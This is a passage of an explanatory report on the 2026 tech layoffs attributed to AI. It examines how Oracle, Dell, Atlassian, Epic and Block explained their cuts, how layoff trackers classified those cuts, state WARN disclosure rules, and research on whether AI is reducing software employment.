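In a March 31 email, which Business Today (2026) reproduced, Oracle told employees that it was eliminating their roles after considering its "current business needs", a reason that would fit almost any layoff.

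In its annual report in June, Oracle wrote that the AI technologies it uses "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", as Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring* reported. Oracle also said it restructures from time to time because of management changes, product transitions, performance issues, strategic shifts and acquisitions. The American Bazaar (2026) noted that Oracle didn't say how many job cuts each factor had caused.

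The Next Web (2026) called the sentence in Oracle's filing the most candid admission yet that AI is replacing jobs at scale, but it would be true whether AI had replaced 200 jobs at Oracle or 20,000. A company can face legal trouble for false statements in a securities filing, so Oracle presumably had some real cuts in mind, but it did not link the sentence to the March layoffs.

Neither statement gives the reason the press reported most often, that Oracle was saving money for data centers. The closest Oracle came was the remark in its annual report about investments offsetting some of its savings.

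Dell attributed its smaller workforce to "disciplined cost management" and said it was matching its investments to its priorities, according to CFO Dive (2026). Dell didn't give AI as a reason in that passage.

Atlassian's explanation was the most detailed. In a memo to staff, Atlassian (2026) said it was cutting jobs to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales", become profitable sooner under standard accounting rules, and reorganize its leadership. In it, Mike Cannon-Brookes wrote that replacing these roles with AI was not the company's approach, but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI had no effect on the skills Atlassian needed or on the number of roles in some areas.

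Cannon-Brookes had earlier predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*. That could still happen, but the memo shows how quickly a chief executive's account of AI and jobs can change.

Epic's founder, Tim Sweeney, blamed the layoffs on a downturn in *Fortnite* play that began in 2025. In Epic Games' *Today's layoffs* (2026), he told employees that the company was spending far more than it earned. Epic had also found more than $500 million of savings in contracting, marketing and unfilled jobs. He wrote that "the layoffs aren't related to AI" and that if AI made developers more productive, Epic would want as many good developers as possible.

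Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, wrote that AI tools combined with "smaller and flatter teams" had changed what it takes to run a company, and predicted that most companies would make similar job cuts within a year. He said Block's business was strong and that its gross profit had risen 24% in the fourth quarter of 2025. But he also acknowledged that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*).

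### How a reason becomes a statistic

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sorts US job cuts by the reason employers cite. AI was the top reason in March 2026, with 15,341 cuts, or 25% of the total across all industries. Closings were second with 13,931, while employers attributed 8,726 cuts to restructuring and 6,597 to market and economic conditions. For the first quarter, AI ranked only fifth, with 27,645 cuts, or 13%. The firm's release also lists 12,304 as AI's total for the year so far, but that number covers only January and February.

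Challenger doesn't publish the companies behind each reason, so it's unclear how it classified Dell's 11,000 job cuts. If it counted them all under one reason, that reason must be AI, closings or something missing from the release, because the totals for restructuring and market conditions are too small. If Challenger attributed them to AI, Dell accounts for 72% of the AI total, although Dell itself cited costs. If it counted none of them under AI, technology companies made at most about 7,700 of the AI cuts, or about half.

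The category also covers both layoffs that free up money for AI and layoffs in which AI takes over the work. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, described both in the March report. He said that companies were moving money from jobs to AI investments, and that AI was replacing roles at technology companies, where it can write code.

Employers kept attributing job cuts to AI at close to March's rate, on average, through November. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives Challenger's AI total through November as 142,393, or 21% of all cuts. That implies an average of about 14,300 a month from April onward, slightly below March. The monthly numbers were uneven, with three quiet months before a jump in November. Challenger said consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI too.

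RationalFX's figure is much higher. The firm attributed 48% of the tech layoffs it counted in the first quarter to AI (37,638 of 78,557). Oracle's 25,254 layoffs, which the firm called "entirely AI-driven" according to ITEdgeNews (2026), make up two-thirds of the AI total.

Weeks earlier, RationalFX had attributed about 20% of layoffs to AI, or 9,238 of 45,363, according to BusinessGhana's *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs* (2026). Oracle's entry in that list was 254 (TechTrends, 2026). It then rose by exactly 25,000, so the later figure is almost certainly a round estimate added to Oracle's old California cuts. That increase made up 88% of the growth in RationalFX's AI count, so AI's share rose from 20% to 48% mostly because of RationalFX's decision about Oracle.

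The next table shows how much that decision affects three counts. Only RationalFX's 48% is a published figure. The Layoffs.fyi shares are ranges because the reasons for about 2,200 of the March layoffs are unknown or unclear. The Challenger row adds 20,000 Oracle layoffs, the lower end of TD Cowen's estimate, because Challenger seems to have left Oracle out.

| Count | Oracle layoffs | AI share if Oracle counts as AI | AI share if it doesn't |
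|---|---|---|---|
| RationalFX, first quarter | 25,254 | 48% | 16% |
| Layoffs.fyi, March | 30,000 | 69% to 74% | 3% to 8% |
| Challenger plus Oracle, March | 20,000 | 44% | 19% |

Amazon's 16,000 layoffs in January affect RationalFX's AI-attributed share nearly as much as Oracle's do. If RationalFX had attributed both companies' layoffs to AI, the share would have been 68%.

TradingPlatforms later reclassified Amazon's layoffs. In April, Oman Observer reported that TradingPlatforms had described them as an effort to simplify the company's organization and left them off its list of the largest AI layoffs. A later TradingPlatforms count attributed 90,065 of 160,377 tech layoffs to AI, including 17,094 at Amazon. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) mentions chief executive Andy Jassy's expectation that AI would shrink the corporate workforce alongside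 the Amazon entry. If Amazon's layoffs were not attributed to AI, the share would drop from 56% to about 45%, less than the "more than half" in the headline.

Jassy had made that prediction in June 2025. After the first round of layoffs that October, he instead blamed "culture" and too many layers of management (Zillman, 2026, *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*). TradingPlatforms could therefore have quoted him in support of either classification.

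Smaller entries on RationalFX's AI list, such as eBay's 800 job cuts, have the same problem. eBay announced the cuts about a week after it announced a plan to buy the secondhand fashion app Depop for $1.2 billion, according to Axios' *Mass layoffs* (2026). Some of the cuts may have had more to do with the acquisition than with AI.

TradingPlatforms' account of Oracle is also inconsistent. In April, it wrote that AI was not directly replacing Oracle's workers at scale and that Oracle was cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure. Later in the same analysis, it wrote that automation was replacing administrative, support and technical roles at Oracle.

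News reports on these numbers may give only the second explanation, that AI has reduced the need for human workers. Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees in the first quarter* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, gave that explanation for all 37,638 job cuts that RationalFX attributed to AI. If Oracle cut jobs to pay for data centers, the explanation is wrong for most of them.

Layoffs.fyi is more open about combining different causes. On the site's AI page, Lee includes layoffs that fund AI investment, replace people with AI or respond to AI-driven disruption of the market. Atlassian's layoff arguably fits all three, because the company was raising money for AI, it needed fewer people in some roles, and investors feared that AI would make its products obsolete. Lee also counts layoffs that the press attributes to AI, so a layoff may appear on the page even if the employer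 never mentioned AI.

### Why a company might exaggerate AI's role, or hide it

AI washing means naming AI as the reason for job cuts that have other causes. According to Zillman, the market research firm Forrester also applies the term to companies that cut staff too early because they hope AI will save them money. This broader use blurs a useful distinction, because a company that sincerely expects AI to take over some work is cutting jobs because of AI, even if it turns out to be wrong. It misleads people only if it claims that AI can already do the work.

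The main motive for exaggeration is to please investors. The consultancy Oxford Economics argued in January that blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak demand or excessive hiring. It suspected that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*). Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, advised people to read past the headlines of such announcements because companies often write that they expect AI to cover the work, which means it hasn't yet done so.

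The jump in Block's shares seems to fit this account, but investors may simply have liked the lower costs. Oracle's shares also rose by more than 4% on the day of its layoffs, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push*, even though Oracle's email did not mention AI.

Some companies have a second motive, because they sell AI. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, has said the company needed fewer people after AI took over part of its customer support work. Salesforce sells AI software for customer support, so his statement also promotes its product. Oracle, which rents out computers for AI, also benefits if other businesses believe AI saves labor.

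A company has more reason to play AI down when it addresses employees. In August, researchers writing in Fortune (2026) reported that, in millions of reviews on the job site Glassdoor, comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general. Companies whose employees disliked AI also tended to be less productive. The researchers took this to mean that resentment lowers productivity, but struggling companies may also introduce AI in ways that employees resent. Either way, a manager who has just laid off thousands of people has little to gain by telling the remaining employees that software could replace them next.

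Oracle's two statements match this pattern, since it cited "organizational change" to staff and AI to investors. This is only weak evidence that Oracle deliberately gave each audience a different reason, because dismissal emails are usually vague and annual reports have to cover many risks.

A statement is easier to believe when it embarrasses the company. Sweeney admitted that Epic's main product was losing players and that the company was spending more than it earned. Epic is also privately held, so he had no share price to support. Dorsey's admission of overhiring is embarrassing too, so it deserves more weight than his prediction about other companies. It also weakens the claim that AI alone made 4,000 people unnecessary.

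### Are executives cutting jobs for what AI might do?

A survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries suggests that employers make most AI-related cuts because of what they expect AI to do. Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who heads the Return on AI Institute, wrote about the survey in Harvard Business Review and found that only 2% of organizations had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reported that about 60% had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI and about 90% had slowed or frozen hiring.

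Davenport and Srinivasan concluded that cuts in anticipation of AI were thirty times as common as cuts from its actual use. That probably overstates the difference, because the 2% for actual use covers only large cuts, while the 60% for anticipation includes planned reductions and seems to include small ones. Both are percentages of organizations, so they don't show how many people lost their jobs for either reason. The institute also works with a company that sells training, one of the remedies the report recommends.

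McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount at their organizations within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, but 39% expected it to in the next year. The 14% is higher than Davenport and Srinivasan's 2%, probably because it includes reductions of any size.

When the consultancy KPMG asked chief executives of large US companies a different question, only 9% said they would reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, and 55% expected AI to increase their hiring (Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026)). The 9% and 60% figures are too far apart for either to be used as a measure of how common AI-related layoffs are.

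The evidence that companies cut staff before AI produces results is more consistent. Gartner found that companies were cutting staff whether or not AI was producing returns, according to Fortune (2026). John Graham, who works on a survey of finance chiefs at Duke University, told Fortune (2026) in March that the productivity gains executives described were more hoped for than real and had not yet shown up in revenue.

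Rehiring also suggests that cuts were premature. HRD cites research by the outplacement firm Careerminds, which found that nearly a third of employers that had laid off staff because of AI had since refilled between a quarter and half of the roles. Another 36% had refilled more than half. Some found that the AI tools needed more human judgment than expected.

Oxford Economics went further and doubted that AI was replacing many workers. AI accounted for only 4.5% of US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025 in Challenger's data, while market and economic conditions accounted for more than four times as many. The firm also argued that if AI were replacing labor on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and it generally wasn't.

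The first of those arguments is weaker now. Employers attributed 2.6 times as many cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. AI's share of all cuts rose to 21%, partly because cuts for other reasons fell. But AI washing would produce the same increase if more companies blamed AI because it was a popular explanation.

The productivity argument doesn't depend on what companies say, but it relies on national statistics, which wouldn't show the effect even if AI had replaced all 4,000 people at Block. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI, told Angelo in February that AI had improved rapidly in the preceding months and that competition could push other companies to follow Block. If he is right, a judgment based on 2025 data would miss the change.

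### New York's empty checkbox

Since March 2025, New York State's WARN notice form has had a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology, according to The National Law Review (2026). In about the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box.

HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) noted that those companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools. Giella reported in December 2026 that no notice had cited AI since the change.

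Challenger attributed 5% of US job cuts to AI in 2025. If the same share of New York's 160 companies had ticked the box, eight would have done so. The comparison is rough because Challenger counted jobs, not companies, but it is still surprising that no company ticked it.

Employers may have left the box empty because AI played no part in these layoffs. They may also be reading the question narrowly, so that a company cutting staff to pay for chips, or in the hope of future automation, doesn't tick it. Or they may want to avoid attention from the press, unions and politicians. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether the answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

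If Giella's report covers Oracle's April notice for 62 workers in Westchester County, Oracle didn't cite automation for those layoffs. Less than three months later, it told investors that AI had reduced its workforce. Both statements could be true, since 62 people are a tiny part of the total, but the contrast shows how little the form reveals about a company's layoffs as a whole.

Other states are trying stricter wording. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026 and requires employers to disclose on layoff notices whether AI or another technological change contributed. California's governor signed a similar law on September 30. It requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but leaves the existing size thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law takes effect in July 2027,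 and the state will then publish quarterly summaries.

California's law matters most for tech because so many of the companies have staff there. Its effect will depend largely on what "caused by" means in practice. A company that lays people off to pay for data centers could argue that its budget, not AI, caused the layoff.

New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would require companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects on hiring and business practices, according to Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The annual reports could capture hiring freezes and small layoffs, which never appear on WARN notices. A bipartisan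 bill in Congress would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

### Overhiring, weak products and other explanations

Weak products convincingly explain the layoffs at Epic but not at the others. Atlassian reported that its cloud revenue was growing by more than 25%, and Block's profits were rising. But Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value since January, as traders sold software stocks for fear that AI agents would replace the companies' products. The memo's emphasis on profitability makes sense for a company under pressure from investors. AI may well have contributed to Atlassian's 1,600 layoffs, as much by lowering its share price as by changing the work itself.

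Pandemic overhiring has wider support as an explanation. Dorsey admitted to it, and Jassy complained about layers added during years of rapid growth. Chris Martin, a researcher at Glassdoor, told Zillman that the layoffs at healthy companies were a hangover from the competition for staff a few years earlier. The chip equipment maker ASML cut 1,700 jobs in January while its sales were growing, saying it wanted to remove unnecessary layers so that engineers could focus on engineering.

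Overhiring can explain why a company had more staff than it needed in 2026, but not why it hadn't let them go earlier. Companies had already cut hundreds of thousands of jobs in 2022 and 2023, and Dell had been shrinking for three years.

Overhiring can also make AI look more capable than it is. If a company has too many people, those who remain after a layoff can absorb the work, and executives can credit AI. The Careerminds results suggest that overhiring is only part of the explanation, since a company with people to spare wouldn't need to refill half the roles it had cut.

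Low revenue per employee, a possible motive at Oracle, gives any company a reason to cut staff whether or not AI works. At Block, for example, fourth-quarter gross profit of $2.87 billion comes to about $287,000 per employee with a staff of 10,000, and $478,000 with 6,000. The layoff immediately raises the figure by two-thirds, without any contribution from AI. A better test of Dorsey's claim is whether Block can sustain its profit with 6,000 people, which will take longer to find out.

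Interest rates are the hardest of these causes to connect to the March layoffs. The usual argument is that cheap borrowing encouraged tech companies to hire during the pandemic, and that they had to cut costs once the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022 and 2023. This fits the layoffs of 2023 much better than those of 2026, and none of the five companies gave interest rates as a reason in the statements above. Oracle is a partial exception because it borrowed heavily, but it needed the loans to build data centers, so its borrowing costs are hard to separate from its spending on AI.

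## Is there independent evidence that AI is replacing tech workers?

Researchers have found that US employers are hiring fewer young people for software work, and AI is plausibly part of the reason. The evidence that AI is replacing tech workers who already have jobs is much weaker. In the most detailed US payroll study, young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI were leaving their jobs at a lower rate than in 2022.

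### Young software developers

The most quoted number comes from Stanford University researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who reported in August 2025 that US employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20%. *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace* (Sivan) gives the period as October 2022 to July 2025. People still cite the figure as if it were current. Collie (2026) used it in May, when the data was ten months old, in *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*.

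The 20% is a before-and-after change with no comparison group, and it starts near the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The researchers are more careful in their main estimates, which compare young workers in occupations where AI could do or speed up many of the tasks with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations.

The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

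Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers say that young workers' employment in the exposed groups is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others, with 89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

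Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% across all ages, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so the data shows no general loss of jobs to AI.

The published estimates have risen, partly because the method changed. The November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gave 16%.

| Data through | Method | Shortfall for ages 22 to 25 |
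|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Adjusted for changes at each firm | 13% |
| September 2025 | Adjusted for changes at each firm | 16% |
| July 2025 | Simple comparison | 15% |
| June 2026 | Simple comparison | 19% |

The increase from 15% to 19% is the fair comparison. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, also acknowledges that the firm-adjusted estimates had become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis.

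### Could something else explain the gap?

Critics have proposed other causes, including higher interest rates, remote work and pandemic disruption to education. The Stanford researchers tested these by adding controls when they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

| Controls added | Gap for ages 22 to 25, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
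| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the result. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the control relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly through goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work.

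Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation, because controlling for it halves the gap. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, this control removes part of AI's real effect. But the pandemic may instead have left graduates less prepared for work, in which case the control removes a cause unrelated to AI. It isn't clear from the data which is true.

The gap also began to open before ChatGPT. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020, but have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed their early pandemic gain, and the other 17 took them below their position in 2018 and 2019. The fall continued past November 2022, around when a return to normal would have ended.

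Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked their results against a large government survey for 2022 to 2024. Across all industries, the survey showed a gap of only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. In professional, information and financial services, which are closer to tech, the two sources nearly matched, at 21 and 23 points. The survey estimate has a wide margin of about 14 points either way, but the payroll result looks more reliable for office work than for the whole economy.

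The researchers obtained similar results when they left out tech firms or computer occupations, which helps to rule out a slump in tech as the cause of the overall pattern. But a slump could still have caused the 20% fall among young developers. They may have suffered from overhiring, or from a tax change in 2022 that stopped US companies from deducting software development costs immediately, as well as from AI.

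Young developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference later shrank. One would expect their pay to lag if employers simply wanted fewer of them. The jobs that companies stopped filling may have been mainly lower-paid junior ones, which would raise young developers' average pay without anyone getting a raise.

Records of new graduates show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that employment among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Moves into lower-paying industries explain part of the fall in earnings. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported that conditions for computer science graduates were as tough as in a major recession. However,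 a graduate's major doesn't show whether a particular employer turned them down because it was using AI.

### Coders of all ages

A slowdown among young developers could just mean that companies prefer experienced ones. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto looked at everyone in programming-heavy occupations, about 3.7% of US workers. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare employment growth before and after November 2022.

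| Industries | Coder employment growth per year before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Where more than 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| All others | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Coder employment was therefore still growing overall, but it had stopped growing in the industries that depend on coders most.

These industries might have slowed down for other reasons, such as weak demand. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if they had stayed the same share of each industry's workforce. After ChatGPT's release, the actual number of coders still grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than the calculated number, so the industries' own slowdown doesn't fully explain the slowdown in coding jobs.

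With about 5.7 million coders in the US, 3 points a year adds up to roughly half a million jobs in a little over three years. That is more than ten times the 45,800 layoffs recorded worldwide for March.

The study's main weakness is that it attributes any change in coder employment around the end of 2022 to ChatGPT. Companies that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic would have slowed hiring at about the same time, which would also have lowered their proportion of coders. Coder employment was still fairly close to its 2016–2019 trend, so part of the slowdown may just be the end of an unusual boom.

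Much other research has a similar limitation. As Brookings explains, most studies rank occupations by how much AI could affect them and then compare employment trends, without observing whether the employers use AI. The rankings also differ. Crane and Soto compared two popular ones and found that only about half of the workers in one's top group were also in the other's. That matters less for tech, because both rankings put at least 98% of coders in the top group.

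### Do companies that buy AI employ fewer people?

The widely reported 10.2% rise in headcount comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), which uses data on which companies pay for AI. The study matched payments made through the corporate card provider Ramp with online career profiles collected by Revelio Labs, covering 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. It counted firms as adopters once they had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compared them with firms that adopted AI later.

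Only the third of adopters that initially spent the most per employee saw that rise. Headcount at the others was 0.6% lower than at the comparison firms, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Among companies that spent heavily on AI, engineering headcount was about 7% higher and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Companies that use AI intensively are therefore not necessarily cutting junior staff.

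But the heavy spenders averaged only 27 employees, so a 10.2% increase is fewer than three people per firm. All 1,664 firms together employed about 44,000 people, fewer than the tracker listed as laid off in March. They were also already growing quickly, and in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, their headcount trend differed from that of the comparison firms, so AI may not explain the later growth.

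"Heavy" spending in the Ramp study was also modest, at about $34 per employee a month, or $400 a year. Atlanta Fed (2026) estimated that US firms would spend roughly $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, 50% more than the year before. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the Ramp study provides little evidence about companies using AI on a much larger scale.

The Stanford and Ramp results could both be right. ADP's sample leans toward large employers, and the fixed set of firms excludes new ones. Young developers who would once have joined a big company may be finding work at startups instead. But the extra jobs at Ramp's heavy spenders come to only about 4,500, so these firms alone can't make up for much of the shortfall.

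Clearer evidence of substitution comes from freelance work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) found that companies that had spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT later bought more AI and cut their freelance spending. According to Kharazian and colleagues' summary, AI spending rose by about three cents for each dollar cut from freelance spending. AI may be doing the same work at a fraction of the price, or the companies may have cut most of the freelance work for other reasons. Ending a freelancer's contract isn't a layoff, so these cuts wouldn't appear on Layoffs.fyi.

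Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The executives reported little impact from AI so far, although about 69% of their firms were using it. The survey relies on the executives' judgment and has no comparison group, and its US figure for AI use dates from November 2025, before the March layoffs.

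It also covers the whole economy, which could hide a large change in tech. If US companies had replaced a tenth of their coders, total employment would have fallen by less than 0.4%, and an executive at a typical firm might not have noticed.

### The people nobody hired

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report estimated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

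The estimate extends the growth trend from 2005 to 2019, which would have produced about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, compared with the actual number of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* used the 2015 to 2019 trend for a similar group of industries and found a shortfall of about 3 million jobs. Neither number is a count of people or shows what caused the gap. The Burning Glass researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

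Employment totals can't show whether employment fell because of layoffs or because employers left vacancies unfilled. The ADP records can, because they show people joining and leaving each firm. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed for young workers, but hiring slowed more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Departures fell at least as much there as in the least exposed occupations, the opposite of what one would expect if employers were replacing young staff with AI.

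However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues that used California unemployment claims and found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs. California has a large share of the tech industry, so national data may understate layoffs there. Official figures also show the layoff rate rising in the information sector.

Layoff trackers don't count the hires that companies choose not to make. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 developers. One lays off 100 of them in a day, and the other lets 100 leave over a year without replacing them. Both end up with 900, but Layoffs.fyi would list only the first company's 100 layoffs, because the second had no layoffs to announce. The second company could easily do more harm to a new graduate looking for work, because it filled no vacancies all year.

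Dell is an unintended exception because its entry is a net fall in headcount, which includes some jobs the company left unfilled.

Employers have good reasons to shrink through turnover rather than layoffs. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter on the effects of AI, argues that firing people requires severance pay, hurts morale, and loses experience that the company needs to use AI well. Normal turnover produces the same reduction within a few years. Human resources executives also see AI's effects more in combined roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

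If that is right, a sudden cut as large as Oracle's makes more sense as a way to save money quickly than as a way to replace workers with AI. But a company that expects AI to improve very fast might not want to wait for people to leave on their own.

### What AI can do, and what that proves

AI was already writing a lot of software by the spring of 2026. In April, the month after Oracle's layoffs, Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to Collie. On one software engineering benchmark, the best score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, have continued to improve since March. As of December 2026, they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

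This makes replacement possible. It also makes older studies less useful, because results from 2025 can't show what companies did with the agents of late 2026.

But companies don't use AI for everything it can do. Kharazian and colleagues cite research by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, who looked at what people asked the company's Claude models to do. AI could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but they found meaningful use for only 33%.

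Writing code is only part of a developer's job, which also includes deciding what to build and talking to customers. Many of the people who lost jobs in March weren't developers. Oracle, for example, also cut sales staff, whose work coding agents don't do.

Even where AI does much of the coding, the effect on jobs depends on how much software customers want:

developers needed = software wanted ÷ software each developer can produce

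If AI triples what each developer can produce and demand stays the same, a company needs a third as many developers. If demand also triples, it needs as many as before. If demand grows more than that, it has to hire.

TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that the last case describes the history of software. Better tools made programs cheaper, and demand rose so much that the number of developers grew. Collie, who runs a consulting firm of about 50 people, gives a small example. The firm hired its first full-stack developer in January 2026 and its second in April, because AI had made a one-person software team worth paying for. The firm sells data and AI services, so Collie is not a neutral source.

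Crane and Soto point out that demand probably responds more slowly than employers do, since businesses need time to develop new products. Tech employment could therefore fall for some years and then recover. The earlier growth in the number of developers also happened while people still had to write most of the code, so it may not predict what happens when agents can complete whole projects.

### How to recognize replacement at one company

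To show that AI replaced workers at a particular company, one would have to track what happened to their work after they left. Suppose a company has 100 support engineers who solve 10,000 customer problems a month, and it lays off 40 of them.

| What happens to the 10,000 problems | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| AI solves 4,000 and the remaining staff solve 6,000 | AI replaced the workers |
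| The remaining staff solve all 10,000 without AI | The company had too many people |
| Contractors solve 4,000 | The work moved |
| The company solves only 6,000 | It dropped the work or provides worse service |
| AI solves 4,000 at first, but the company soon rehires 30 people | It cut too early |

The first pattern would be more convincing if similar teams without the AI tools couldn't make the same reduction. Quality matters too, because AI might close the same number of cases while leaving more customers unhappy.

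None of the studies above can show whether AI is replacing workers at a particular company in the March total. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so the Stanford researchers can't identify Oracle's records or compare them with its use of AI. The heavy spenders in Ramp's data are far too small to represent Oracle or Dell.

The companies' own figures provide a little evidence. Oracle's revenue per employee rose sharply in fiscal 2026, but this is a poor test of whether AI took over any work. The March layoffs came only two months before the end of that year, so the people who lost their jobs had helped to produce most of the revenue. Growth in Oracle's data center business and higher contractor costs in its services business also make the increase hard to attribute to AI.

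Dell's workforce shrank steadily, by about 10% a year, while AI coding tools improved enormously. If the tools had been the main cause, the cuts would probably have sped up, although Dell could have had different reasons in different years.

Atlassian's claim that AI had changed how many people it needed is easier to test. If the company keeps releasing software at the same rate without refilling the jobs it cut, the claim will be more plausible. Outsiders can use job advertisements and online career profiles to see whether it is rehiring, but only Atlassian has the records that would show which tasks AI took over.

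## What were the laid-off workers owed, and how did they fare?

US law entitled many of the laid-off workers to 60 days' notice. Oracle appears to have provided it in several states by keeping people on the payroll until about June 1, although they stopped working on March 31. It offered US staff 4 to 26 weeks of severance pay, much less than Block had offered a month earlier.

Nobody has published data on how the people laid off in March fared. Among US workers who lost long-held jobs in the three years before January 2026, about two-thirds were working again by that month. Only about half of those back in full-time jobs earned as much as they had before.

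### The emails of March 31

Oracle's layoff emails arrived at about 6 a.m. local time from "Oracle Leadership". The Next Web reported that recipients had no warning from managers or the personnel department and immediately lost access to company systems. But HR Reporter's *Oracle cuts up to 30,000 jobs worldwide* quotes an email saying that access to computers, email, voicemail and files would end "soon".

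An Oracle engineer in India who kept his job described a colleague's layoff in ThePrint's *Fear & despair outside Oracle office. ‘It was ruthless, we’re all replaceable’* (2026). The colleague received an email at exactly 6 a.m. with a link for signing a termination letter online, and by the afternoon he could no longer use Slack, email or his laptop. The engineer also said that a manager had called to explain the cuts and ask him not to talk to the press.

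Oracle did much the same in its next round, emailing employees on Monday, September 14, that it was their last working day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*. Oracle had signalled more cuts to investors the previous Friday, when it said it was setting aside another $700 million for restructuring, including "additional actions that we expect to take".

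### Sixty days' notice in the US

Even at a large employer, the WARN Act doesn't cover every layoff, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Legal Aid at Work's *The W.A.R.N. Act* lists three events that trigger the duty to give notice:

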